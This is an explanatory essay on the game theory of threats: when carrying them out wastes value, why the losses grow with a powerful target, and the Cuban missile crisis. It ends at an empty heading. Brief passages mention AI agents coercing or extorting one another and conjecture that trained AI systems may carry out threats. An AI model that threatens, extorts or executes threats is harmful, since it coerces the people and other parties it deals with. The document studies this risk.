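# Threats against powerful agents: when carrying them out wastes value, and why the losses can be large

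## What a threat is, and when carrying it out is wasteful

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they meet a demand. States threaten one another with war or tariffs, kidnappers threaten to kill hostages, and companies threaten their rivals with price wars and lawsuits. Economists and political scientists have studied threats since the early Cold War, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Some AI researchers now study them too, because AI systems that bargain for people or governments could make or face threats.

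When a threat works, the target meets the demand and the threatener leaves the target alone. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target is harmed, the threatener spends whatever resources that takes, and the demand is still unmet. Usually both would have done better if they had made a deal or if the threatener had never made the threat. An outcome is wasteful, or "Pareto-inferior" in economics, when another achievable outcome would have been better for both threatener and target. It is a little odd that agents who can reason ever end up with a wasteful outcome.

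A target gives in if it meets the demand and refuses if it doesn't. A threatener carries out, or executes, a threat when it does the threatened harm after a refusal. With a compellent threat, the threatener wants the target to do something or hand something over, as in extortion. With a deterrent threat, it wants the target not to do something it hasn't yet done, such as crossing a border. A deterrent threat can stand for decades without anyone testing it, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target could avoid both meeting the demand and suffering the harm by stalling forever.

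### Warnings and promises

In *Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling used "threat" more narrowly than most people do. In his sense, you make a threat when you say you will do something that you would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. If you would want to do it anyway, you are only giving a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, while telling him that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. A warning passes on true information and can leave both sides better off by preventing something neither wants.

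The distinction between a threat and a warning is less clear when a threatener first commits itself to doing the harm after a refusal, and only then tells the target. The threatener is then reporting a fact, and Schelling accepts that the announcement has become a kind of warning. The threatening happened earlier, when the threatener changed its own incentives.

A threat also has to contain a promise. The target must believe that it will be harmed if it refuses and spared if it complies. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that violence can influence a choice only if someone can still withhold it. In an example from his earlier book, the target gets 5 if it refuses and the threatener does nothing, and 1 if it refuses and the threatener punishes it. If it complies, it gets 4 if the threatener spares it and 0 if the threatener punishes it anyway. With a threat alone, the target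 expects 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, so it refuses. Adding a believable promise raises the payoff it expects for complying to 4, so it complies.

In that example the threatener would gain one unit by breaking its word and harming a target that complied. It therefore has to convince the target both that refusing will bring harm and that complying will prevent it, and convincing the target of the first doesn't establish the second. Schelling gives the example of a government hunting for spies, which can't draw them out just by vowing relentless pursuit. It also has to offer immunity to those who come forward. A target's incentive to comply depends on how much more likely harm is if it refuses than if it complies. A threatener known for hurting people whether or not they comply gives them no such incentive, however frightening it may be.

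### The threat game

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda about how advanced AI systems might fail to cooperate, illustrates the waste with a small game. The game does not depend on AI. A threatener can give up something of value to commit itself to harming the target unless the target hands something over. The target is either the kind that gives in or the kind that refuses. The numbers show how much each side values the result, with the target's number first.

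| | Threatener makes the threat | Threatener makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

The bottom left cell shows what happens when the threat is carried out. The target gets −10, which is worse than the −5 from giving in or the 0 from not being threatened. The threatener gets −2, which is worse than the 5 or 0 it would get in those cases. Both sides would prefer any other cell in the table.

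This isn't true of the other outcomes. Compared with no threat, a successful threat moves 5 from the target to the threatener, so successful extortion isn't wasteful in this narrow sense. The objection to it has to rest on something else, such as fairness or the effort people put into extorting and guarding against extortion.

The game has two Nash equilibria, or pairs of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. In one, the threatener threatens and the target gives in. In the other, the target is set to refuse and the threatener, knowing this, makes no threat. Clifton points out that the players may fail to coordinate on either. The threatener threatens, expecting the target to give in, while the target refuses, expecting firmness to prevent threats, and the payoffs are −10 and −2.

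With these numbers, a threatener can gain on average even if most of its threats fail. If it thinks the target will give in with probability *g*, the threat is worth 5*g* − 2(1 − *g*) to it on average, which is above zero whenever *g* is more than 2/7, or about 29%. A threatener near that threshold would carry out about five of every seven threats and roughly break even, without having made a mistake by its own accounting. Its targets would lose between 8 and 9 per threat on average.

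### Why a single threat should never come true

In Clifton's sequential version, the threatener first decides whether to make a threat, and the target then decides whether to give in. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. The table has no entry for backing down because the threatener there has already committed to carrying out the threat. We will assume that backing down leaves both sides at 0.

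We can predict the outcome by reasoning backward from the threatener's final choice. After a refusal, the threatener gets −2 for doing the harm and 0 for dropping the matter. The harm can't undo the refusal, so the threatener drops the matter. The target can predict this, so it refuses. The threatener can predict the refusal, so it sees nothing to gain from threatening. Game theorists call the result a subgame perfect equilibrium: a set of strategies that would still be a Nash equilibrium if play began at any later point, including points the players never expect to reach. By this reasoning, rational agents who meet only once never carry out threats, because nobody believes the threats.

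People do carry out threats, so some part of the setup must often be false. The most direct way to change the setup is commitment, a step that removes the threatener's later option to back down or penalizes backing down. Schelling collected ways of doing this. A threatener can stake its reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further losses. A driver can go too fast to stop, so that the other car has to yield. Easier substitutes include bluffing about the losses or feigning a thirst for revenge, although Schelling suspected that the truly vengeful do this best.

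Having the means to carry out a threat may not be enough to make it credible. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling quotes a scene from Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent* where an anarchist walks unmolested past the London police with a flask of nitroglycerin in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. A younger man asks why the police would believe something as absurd as him blowing himself up. The anarchist answers that his character convinces them he would do it.

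A commitment makes a threat believable if the penalty for backing down is larger than what the threatener would gain by backing down. In the example above, the threatener does better by 2 if it backs down than if it carries out the threat, so any penalty larger than 2 is enough. A smaller penalty would not make the threat believable, and would only leave the threatener worse off when it backed down. Schelling works through a case in which one player needs a penalty of more than 3 to be convincing and the other needs more than 4. If the only available penalties are between 3 and 4, only the first player can make a believable threat.

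He used such cases against a view he found in the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, that a plausible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. He argued that if the target firmly believes the threat, it doesn't matter how much the threatener would suffer, since the harm never happens. That argument depends heavily on the target making no mistakes. Schelling recognized this and accepted that once there is some chance of error, a threatener has to weigh what it would lose by carrying out the threat. The 2/7 threshold comes from such a calculation. If the threatener would lose 20 instead of 2, it would need a target that gives in at least four times out of five.

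Repetition can also make threats credible. A threatener that will face other targets, or the same one again, may accept −2 today so that the next demand meets less resistance. People also often punish unfairness even when they will never meet again. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Rejecting any positive offer therefore means giving up money, but Clifton notes that experimenters typically find that people refuse splits they consider unfair. Rejecting a low offer has the same structure as executing a threat in a one-off game. Clifton infers that executed threats may remain a feature of systems with humans in the loop, and conjectures that the same may be true of AI systems that pick up similar habits from training alongside other agents.

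None of this makes it attractive to carry out a threat that has failed. Schelling describes a stage between the refusal and the harm when both sides want the commitment undone. The threat has already failed to change the target's choice, and the threatener's only reason to carry it out is the commitment. But each way of undoing the commitment leads to a different settlement, so the two sides prefer different ways and may fail to cooperate on any of them. If the threatener had built in a way out beforehand, the threat would have been less believable to a target who could see it. So whatever makes a threat more likely to work also makes it harder to call off if it fails. In the worst case, the target has firmly committed to refusing before the threatener commits to the threat, so the threatener's commitment can only guarantee the harm to both.

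### The same puzzle in war

Political scientists ask a parallel question about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. However a war ends, both would have been better off agreeing to the same result beforehand.

Suppose countries A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of taking all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers a settlement to war if it gets more than 50, and B does if it gets more than 30, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width, 20 here, is the sum of what the two sides lose by fighting.

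This arithmetic shows that many familiar explanations of war are inadequate. Even if A expected to gain more by fighting than by doing nothing, and no world government could prevent the war, a better deal could still have been available. Fearon's result assumes that the two sides recognise that there is one true probability of A winning, that they don't enjoy gambling over the stakes, and that the stakes are divisible. Under these assumptions, he finds three ways in which rational leaders could still end up fighting.

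**Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't. If A puts its chance of winning at 60% while B puts its own at 65%, A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 55, which together exceed the 100 available. In principle they could share what they know. But each has a reason to exaggerate, because looking strong brings a better deal, and so each has a reason to disbelieve the other. Fearon emphasizes this incentive to misrepresent because ignorance would explain very little if the two sides could fix it by talking.

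A side that doesn't know its opponent's strength must weigh better terms against a higher risk of war. Suppose B makes a single offer and thinks there is a three in four chance that A is the 60% country above, and a one in four chance that A is stronger and would win 80% of the time. Offering 70 satisfies either version of A and leaves B with 30. Offering 50 satisfies only the weaker version. B then keeps 50 three times in four and otherwise fights a war worth 10 to it, for an average of 40. So B makes the low offer and accepts a 25% chance of war. A threatener makes the same calculation when it doesn't know whether its target would give in. A target that really would refuse can't prove it by saying so, because targets that would give in say the same thing.

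**Inability to commit.** A deal that both sides prefer to war is no use if one of them will want to break it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how this happens when power is shifting, even if neither side is misinformed. A country that is weak now but growing would like to buy off its stronger neighbour by promising generous terms for years to come. But the neighbour knows that the country will want to renegotiate once it has grown. In the simplest version of the model, with patient players, the declining side prefers to fight at once if *D*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where *D* is the coming shift in the odds of victory and *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

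Powell thinks that scholars had relied too much on private information to explain war. Fighters in a long civil war know one another's abilities quite well after a few years, yet they keep fighting. As the British government became surer of what Hitler wanted in the late 1930s, it became less willing to accommodate him. If ignorance were the only obstacle, learning more should have brought a settlement closer. For threats, the commitment problem most often involves the promise that Schelling described. A target may be willing to give in once and still refuse, because it can't stop the threatener from making another demand.

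**Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes, like a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to split. If every division leaves one side worse off than fighting would, there might be no peaceful deal. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts its importance, because states can usually add side payments, link one issue to another, or take turns. He mentions Mafia families that allocated construction contracts by lottery.

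Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation. War over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and both sides lose value by fighting it. A and B could instead draw lots with the same odds, 60% for A and 40% for B. That is worth 60 and 40 to them, against 50 and 30 from war, so a better deal exists. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a lawsuit only if it binds them. The logic of his reply seems right, and Clifton accepts it, offering a version in which two countries let a war simulator they both trust decide who gets the prize. That leaves private information and the inability to commit as explanations for war.

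### When execution is not wasteful

The analysis so far has covered only two parties and assumed that harming people is purely a loss to whoever does it. Either assumption can be wrong. It helps to assess separately how carrying out a threat affects the threatener, the threatener and target combined, and the world, which includes bystanders and all the future targets who hear about it.

A threatener may value the harm itself. Fearon makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, and it extends to anyone who wants the target to suffer. But execution can still be wasteful in these cases. Suppose Clifton's threatener gets 3 units of satisfaction from hurting the target, so that execution is worth 1 to it instead of −2. It now prefers execution to silence, but both sides would still do better if the target gave in. The target would get −5 instead of −10, and the threatener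 5 instead of 1. If more satisfaction raised the value of execution to 6, the threatener would prefer execution to its original demand. But both sides would still do better if the target, which stands to lose 10, handed over something worth 7 to each of them. As long as the target can hand over something that both sides value equally, execution stops being wasteful for the pair only when the threatener gains more from the harm than the target loses, as an extremely spiteful one could. Execution could also avoid being wasteful if the threatener wants nothing the target can give. Whether a spiteful agent's pleasure should count as a benefit at all is a question for moral philosophy.

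Carrying out a threat may also benefit the threatener directly. For example, a landlord who threatens to evict a tenant may have another waiting who will pay more. Schelling would call this a warning, since the landlord would be glad to go through with it, and backward reasoning gives the tenant no grounds for doubt. The same test for waste applies. If the new tenancy is worth 12 to the landlord and staying is worth 10 to the old tenant, eviction is not wasteful for the two of them, because no payment from the tenant could leave both better off. If the new tenancy is worth only 8, some payment could, so eviction wastes value between them. Carrying out a threat can also help or harm third parties, which changes the total gain or loss. A price war hurts both firms but gives their customers cheaper goods, at least while it lasts.

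A threatener may also carry out a threat to build a reputation. Clifton's threatener loses 2 by doing so and gains 5 each time a later target gives in, so it benefits if carrying out the threat leads to more than 0.4 additional capitulations on average. Schelling noticed that this works best when a threatener can divide a large threat into small ones. A donor country that trims aid slightly after each small misuse of funds is easier to believe than one that threatens to end the whole programme, and the first few cuts show the recipient that the donor will follow through, without doing much damage. Even when the threatener benefits, it and the target together still lose, because giving in would have left the threatener's reputation just as strong and saved the target 5. The world does even worse when the threats are extortionate, because the 5 that each later target hands over is only a transfer,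 and the threatener and today's target together lose 12 to bring it about.

The case for carrying out a threat is strongest when doing so upholds a deterrent policy that prevents something worse, as courts and prisons do. Suppose that a hundred people would each commit an act that takes 50 units of welfare from its victims, and that the prospect of punishment stops ninety of them. On Clifton's figures, punishing each of the remaining ten loses 12 units, 10 for the offender and 2 for the punisher, for a total of 120. The ninety prevented acts would have taken 4,500 from their victims. Adding up welfare like this is crude, and it leaves out whatever the ninety would have gained, but the gap is large enough to remain after substantial corrections. Each of the ten punishments, taken alone, is still a loss to both the punisher and the punished, and the policy justifies them only if skipping them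 would weaken it.

An extortionist could describe its conduct in nearly the same words, since it too is enforcing a rule and keeping up its credibility. The difference is that punishing people who won't pay prevents only non-payment.

Deterrence also has running costs. Powell observes that a state must keep buying the forces that make its threats believable, and that it may prefer to fight if it expects to lose less by removing the danger than by deterring the opponent forever. Such a war can make sense for the state that starts it, but it may still be wasteful for the two states together if both could have disarmed and neither could trust the other to do it.

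Even a good deterrent policy doesn't automatically justify carrying out the harm it threatens. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2022) distinguishes harming someone to make a wrongful act impossible from threatening harm to dissuade them from it. Her example is a military commander, who may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation even though carrying it out would ordinarily be wrong. If the enemy attacks anyway, the commander can no longer use the reasons for making the threat as reasons for carrying it out. An enemy who knows the commander thinks this way will doubt the threat, so even a scrupulous commander has some motive to give up control of the decision in advance.

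## Why a threat can cost more when the target is powerful

In the examples so far, the target has had 10 units to lose. Some researchers worry that threats could destroy far more if the target controlled much more. Clifton suggests that losses from inefficient bargaining "may massively increase" with the capabilities of the actors, and that failures of cooperation among powerful agents representing human values may be particularly harmful when threats are involved. Clifton gives the point about threats as a reason to study cases such as ransomware and nuclear deterrence, and doesn't derive it from a model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list coercion and extortion among the ways AI agents with different goals could come into conflict, and consider such risks most severe when the agents are powerful and autonomous. Clifton is a co-author, so this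 isn't independent support.

Here a powerful target is one that controls a lot that it or others value, and so has a lot to lose. People also use "powerful" for those who can defend themselves or hit back, but that is a separate matter. An art museum has a great deal to lose and can't retaliate, while a militia in the mountains may own almost nothing worth taking and still make any attacker regret coming. Having a lot to lose tends to attract threats, but being able to resist tends to deter them.

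### More to lose

Clifton's threatener stood to gain 5 if the target gave in and lose 2 if it didn't, so the threat was worth making only if the target would give in more than about 29% of the time. In general, if a threatener gains *g* when the target gives in and loses *c* when it has to carry out the threat, it comes out ahead on average whenever the chance of the target giving in is more than *c*/(*c* + *g*).

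A hypothetical target ten times larger would lose 100 if the threatener carried out the threat and would hand over 50 by giving in. If the threatener would still lose only 2 by carrying out the threat, the threshold falls to 2/52, or just under 4%.

Suppose also that the threatener thinks either target has a 5% chance of giving in. Threatening the small target would lose the threatener 1.65 on average, so it leaves that target alone. Threatening the large one would gain it 0.6 on average, so it makes the threat, and 95 times out of 100 it ends up carrying it out. The large target loses 97.5 on average, so the two together lose about 97.

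| | Gain if target gives in | Damage to target | Cost to threatener | Threat pays if chance of giving in exceeds | Joint loss if carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small target | 5 | 10 | 2 | 29% | 12 |
| Large target, same cost | 50 | 100 | 2 | 4% | 102 |
| Large target, ten times the cost | 50 | 100 | 20 | 29% | 120 |

In the bottom row, harming the larger target costs ten times as much, and the threshold goes back to 29%. A threatener who expects a 5% chance of success would then threaten neither target. Carrying out a threat against the large target would destroy 120 instead of 12, the same total as carrying out one threat against each of ten small targets. So if Clifton's claim is that a powerful target leads to more waste than the same wealth spread over many weaker ones, it depends on whether the cost of threatening rises as fast as the prize.

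Carrying out a threat can take more resources when the target is powerful. Conquering a large country, for example, usually takes a larger army than conquering a small one. But sometimes the resources needed clearly don't increase. An arsonist needs no more petrol for a warehouse full of paintings than for one full of straw, and the same malicious software can lock up a large firm's files or a small one's.

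A low threshold also makes it harder for a target to deter threats by refusing to give in. To deter Clifton's threatener, the small target has to convince it that refusal is at least 71% likely, while the large target has to convince it that refusal is over 96% likely. A target that never gives in will still face threats if outsiders can't tell it apart from the occasional target that does. The large target will also attract more kinds of threatener. If outsiders expect either target to give in 5% of the time, threatening the large one is worthwhile for anyone who would lose less than about 2.6 by carrying out the threat, compared with about 0.26 for the small one.

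These figures depend heavily on the assumption that both targets are equally likely to give in. A rich target may find it easier to pay, or it may refuse more often because it expects imitators. The threatener could also demand less than 50. If a demand for 10 had a 40% chance of success, the threatener would expect to gain 2.8 instead of 0.6, and it would carry out the threat 60 times in 100 instead of 95. A sensible threatener would prefer the smaller demand, and the expected joint loss would fall from 97 to about 61. That is still far above what the small target faces, but the size of the loss depends on how greedy the threatener is and how well it understands its target.

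### Paying without destruction

A powerful target can also lose a lot to threats that nobody carries out. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where the players can threaten each other. In his model, each player first commits to a threat and then states a demand. If both demands can be met, the players get what they asked for, and otherwise the threats take effect. Since both players can see what would happen if they failed to agree, they settle, and the threats affect only the terms of the settlement.

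The terms are easy to work out when the players can transfer value one for one, as with money. Each player gets what they would have if the threats were carried out, plus half of what the two save by agreeing. In the small example, the threat would leave the target at −10 and the threatener at −2. Agreeing saves 12, so each gains 6, and the target ends at −4 and the threatener at 4, which means the target pays 4. The large target would be left at −100 and the threatener at −2, so agreeing saves 102, each gains 51, and the target pays 49. As long as the target has no threat of its own, it pays half the difference between what it would lose and what the threatener would lose if the threat were carried out.

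In the 1950 version of the paper for RAND, Nash described two ways to reach his solution. One starts from general properties that a solution ought to have and shows that only one outcome has them all. The other models the negotiation as a game. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that the main rival theories of bargaining with variable threats, including those of Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, agree with Nash's when there are two players, complete information and transferable payoffs. The payments of 4 and 49 therefore don't depend on using Nash's approach in particular.

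Under this solution, a threat benefits the threatener only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling rejected this condition for threats that the target fully believes. In Nash's model, however, the target can hold out for better terms, and a threatener who would lose a lot if the talks failed is less able to refuse them. Later work keeps this feature. Kohlberg and Neyman study how to value a player's position in a game before anyone plays it, taking into account the players' ability to threaten one another. The value developed in *Cooperative Strategic Games* also accounts for the harm that "spoilers" do to themselves.

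The large target pays about twelve times what the small one pays, so it has reason to dislike threats even if nobody carries one out. But that payment is a transfer, while the 97 that the two parties lost in the earlier example went to nobody. Calling threats "costly" to powerful agents can confuse these two problems, and reducing one can worsen the other. For instance, making it easier for targets to pay might prevent some destruction but also attract more threateners and increase the total that targets hand over.

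Nash's players avoid destruction because they know each other's payoffs and can bind themselves to their threats. Neither assumption is safe. If the threatener believes its attack would make the target lose 100, when the real loss would be 30, it will ask for 49, and the target will prefer the attack. The threatener might then want to back down, but in Nash's model it can't.

### Better able to resist

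Now suppose the large target can retaliate if attacked, doing 60 units of damage to the threatener while losing 10 itself. If talks fail, the target now gets −110 and the threatener −62. Agreeing saves 172, of which each gets 86, so the target pays 24 instead of 49. If it could retaliate more severely or with less loss to itself, it might pay nothing. The ability to retaliate gets the target better terms, but a breakdown now destroys 172 units of combined value instead of 102.

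A target's ability to retaliate also makes threats less attractive. Clifton counts retaliation and legal action among the costs that threateners may face. When retaliation is certain, the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat rises from 2 to 62, and the threat is worth making only if the target gives in more than 55% of the time. But retaliation is itself a threat, and the threatener may doubt that the target would accept a cost of 10 to hit back after the harm was done. If it thinks the chance of retaliation is only one in ten, its expected cost is 8 and the threshold falls to 14%. A target that can rely on courts and police has an advantage here, because prosecuting the threatener is part of a prosecutor's job and doesn't require anger or recklessness.

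Defence works whatever the threatener thinks of the target's character. If the large target can limit the damage to 20, it has no reason to concede more than 20. A threatener who demands 10 now needs a 17% chance of success instead of 4%, and carrying out the threat destroys much less. This is why Clifton wants to know how AI might change the balance between attack and defence in areas such as computer security. A change in favour of attackers would leave targets with as much to lose and less protection.

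A target can also try to commit itself to refusing, perhaps by giving control of its money to trustees who are not allowed to pay. A convincing commitment is harder to make when the stakes are larger. If the threatener is committed, the small target does better by 5 if it gives in, so it needs a penalty of more than 5 for giving in to keep it firm. The large target does better by 50, so it needs a penalty of more than 50. Powerful agents can often stake more, and they may have lawyers and institutions that can make such a commitment binding. But if the threatener learns of the commitment only after making its own, the target's refusal guarantees the loss of 102.

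When both sides can do each other a lot of damage, the danger may even make them more careful. Clifton reports a result by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay on disputes in which each side privately knows its own strength, both know the costs of war, and either can reject a settlement. In such disputes, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. The settlement must give each side as much as it would expect from war if it were as strong as possible, and this comes out of what both sides save by avoiding war.

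Something similar happens in the earlier example, where country B didn't know whether A would win a war 60% or 80% of the time. When each side would lose 10 from a war, B made a low offer and accepted a 25% chance of war. If each side would lose 40 instead, an offer of 40 satisfies even the stronger version of A and leaves B with 60. An offer of 20 would satisfy only the weaker version and leave B with 55 on average. B therefore makes the higher offer, and there is no war. Greater destructive power has removed the expected loss in this example, although any war that did happen would destroy four times as much. The reasoning fails if the sides misjudge these losses, and Clifton thinks the exact amount each side would lose is likely to be private.

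### When the threatener is the powerful one

Most political science research on threats and unequal power is about powerful threateners, so it is easy to misapply to powerful targets. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) starts from the puzzle that compellent threats often fail, even though states usually make them against much weaker states, which one would expect to comply.

According to Sechser, giving in to a threat damages the target's reputation. A state that yields once may look like an easy victim and face further demands. A threatener that understands this can still succeed if it compensates the target by asking for less or offering something in return. Sechser argues that military strength makes threateners more likely to underestimate this damage and so offer too little compensation.

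Suppose a target would hand over up to 90 units if it expected no further dealings with the threatener. Giving in would reveal that it is weak and make its next settlement 15 units worse. If it gives that next dispute half the weight of the present one, the damage to its reputation amounts to a loss of 7.5 units, so it will hand over no more than 82.5 today. A threatener who asks for 82.5 gets it, but one who overlooks reputation and asks for 90 ends up in a fight.

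Sechser develops the idea in a formal model and illustrates it with the Soviet Union's threats against Finland in 1939. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a later chapter by Sechser, describes the case in more detail. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, so he demanded a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian isthmus and several islands. His negotiators tried to find Finland's limit by pointing at a map and asking about one island after another, but the Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin moderated some demands but rejected Finnish counteroffers, apparently sure that Finland wouldn't dare to fight. The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. After more than three months, Finland sued for peace and gave up more territory than the Soviets had originally demanded. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war, and the Soviet Union lost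 thousands of aircraft and tanks.

Finland had much less to lose than a great power, but it was very good at inflicting losses on an attacker. The Soviet leaders misjudged *c*, the cost of carrying out their threat. Sechser's 2022 newspaper article, *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, compares the Russian invasion of Ukraine with the Soviet attack on Finland. Both wars fit the argument, but two cases are too few to show that strong states generally misjudge how much their targets care about reputation.

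The later chapter also contains a simpler explanation, in which the strong threatener makes no mistake. It makes one demand for part of a prize that the target owns, and a refusal leads to a war in which the winner takes everything. It doesn't know whether the target is tough, meaning that it would lose little by fighting, or weak. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the target has a 30% chance of being tough. (These numbers are again only an illustration.)

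Suppose a threatener of middling strength would win a war 40% of the time and lose 20 units of value by fighting. A tough target would lose 10 units by fighting, and a weak one 20. Either kind of target would accept a demand for 50, but only a weak one would accept a demand for 60. Demanding 60 would bring the threatener 48 on average, so it demands 50. A stronger threatener would win 60% of the time and lose only 10 by fighting, while a tough target would lose 15 and a weak one 30. Either kind of target would now accept a demand for 75, but only a weak one would accept a demand for 90. Demanding 90 would bring the threatener 78 on average, so it demands 90 and accepts a 30% chance of war.

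The stronger threatener fails more often and still does much better. Sechser concludes that power may make threats less successful because the powerful can risk asking for more. Surprisingly, the same reasoning implies that threats will succeed more often against targets known to be tough, since threateners will ask less of them. A low *c* makes the strong threatener bold here, as it did in the example of the large target. The threatener's own strength reduces what it loses if the target refuses, whereas in that example the target's wealth raised the prize.

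The statistics are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened it with military force. The targets complied fully in 41.4% of them. The rate was 36.2% when the threatener spent more on its military than the target did, and 59.6% when it didn't. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but Sechser cautions that simple comparisons like this can't replace an analysis that accounts for other differences.

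States choose whom to threaten, and Fearon, in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, used a model of crises to argue that these choices distort the expected pattern, in which a threat works better the more the balance of power or interests favours the state making it. A weak state that threatens a stronger one has probably picked its moment well or asked for something small. A strong state may get much of what it wants from neighbours who give way before it makes any threat, and those successes never enter Sechser's dataset. Sechser also counts partial compliance as failure, so a strong state that asks for a great deal and gets half of it counts as having failed. A threat also counts as failed if the target refuses and the threatener then backs down, so these figures don't measure how much value states destroyed by carrying threats out.

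The dataset also doesn't show clearly whether a target's power deters threats or attracts them. In 85.1% of the pairs of threatener and target, the target was a minor power, which might suggest that major powers' ability to resist deters threats more than their wealth attracts them. But there were only eight major powers in the period, and Britain, the Soviet Union and France rank just behind China among the states that received the most threats. Major powers also get involved in more disputes than other states, so their high ranking needn't mean that their wealth attracted the threats.

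The introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War* offers another explanation for some of the failures of strong threateners, which is that they make demands so severe that conceding would endanger the target. Such a target may refuse without considering its reputation. This explanation seems to me compatible with Sechser's later model, in which strength leads to larger demands, but it doesn't require the threatener to gamble that the target is weak.

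In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) examine the promise to spare a target that complies with a threat. They argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, because a state that can easily punish refusal can just as easily make further demands after the target complies. A powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. They tested the theory with a survey experiment in which a nationally representative sample of Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China. According to the study's summary, the results support the theory. However, survey respondents risk nothing by standing firm, and government leaders might respond differently.

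## Nuclear threats between states and between language models

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet troops were installing nuclear missiles that could reach Washington. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. American forces were visibly preparing to bomb and invade the island if the Soviets refused, which made the demand a compellent threat. Kennedy also made a deterrent threat in the same speech, saying that the United States would treat any missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Americas as a Soviet attack and retaliate in full.

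The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that his government would not tell its captains to obey the blockade, although the ships carrying weapons turned back. On 26 October he offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first condition and privately agreed to the second. His brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within months, as long as the Soviets never described this as part of a deal. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October, and the Jupiters were out of Turkey by the following April.

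So the threat succeeded together with a promise and a concession. The Jupiter missiles were obsolete, and Kennedy lost little by giving them up as long as nobody knew he had done so under pressure. Keeping the trade secret protected his reputation, but it also misled onlookers, who for years could believe that firmness alone had worked.

Neither leader had planned the most dangerous moments of the crisis. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. The pilot of another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to escort him back. In the Atlantic, American crews dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear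 torpedo. By some accounts, the captain thought war might have started and wanted to fire the torpedo, but a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The accounts disagree about how close he came to firing it.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A nuclear war over Cuba would have devastated the United States too, so a threat to start one deliberately was hard to believe. Khrushchev, reasoning backward from Kennedy's last choice, should have ignored it. Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was the "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener creates a real risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, rather than claiming it will choose disaster, and keeps this up until the target gives in. If someone in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it and drown you both unless you row, you may not believe him, but he can create a real risk by rocking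 the boat. The blockade created a similar risk, because each day it lasted brought more chances for incidents like those of 27 October.

Suppose a leader would lose 10 by backing down and 100 in a disaster. If the other side is sure to yield to a firm stand unless disaster comes first, the leader does better by standing firm as long as the risk of disaster is below 10%. An opponent who would lose 20 by backing down can tolerate a risk of up to 20%. If both leaders knew this, the first would back down at once and neither would run any risk. In practice, each leader knows only their own limit and has a reason to exaggerate it.

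The risk can also build up in small steps. Suppose each day of a standoff carries a 2% risk of disaster. A leader who would lose 10 by backing down gains by waiting one more day if the opponent has more than about an 18% chance of yielding that day. Both leaders could judge every morning that the chance is that high, and both could be wrong. After ten days, the total risk of disaster would have been about 18%, more than either leader would have accepted at the start even in return for certain victory.

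We should therefore count the risk of disaster as part of the loss from a threat, even if the crisis ends peacefully. If a crisis carries a 10% risk of a disaster in which each side would lose 100, the expected loss is 20 for the two together, twice what the losing side would have given up by yielding on the first day. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later recalled that the president put the odds of war between one in three and even. At one in three, standing firm makes sense only if backing down would be at least a third as bad as the war. Kennedy may not have meant the figure as a calculation, but it helps explain why he was willing to give up the Jupiters.

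### Why make a threat that would be a catastrophe to carry out?

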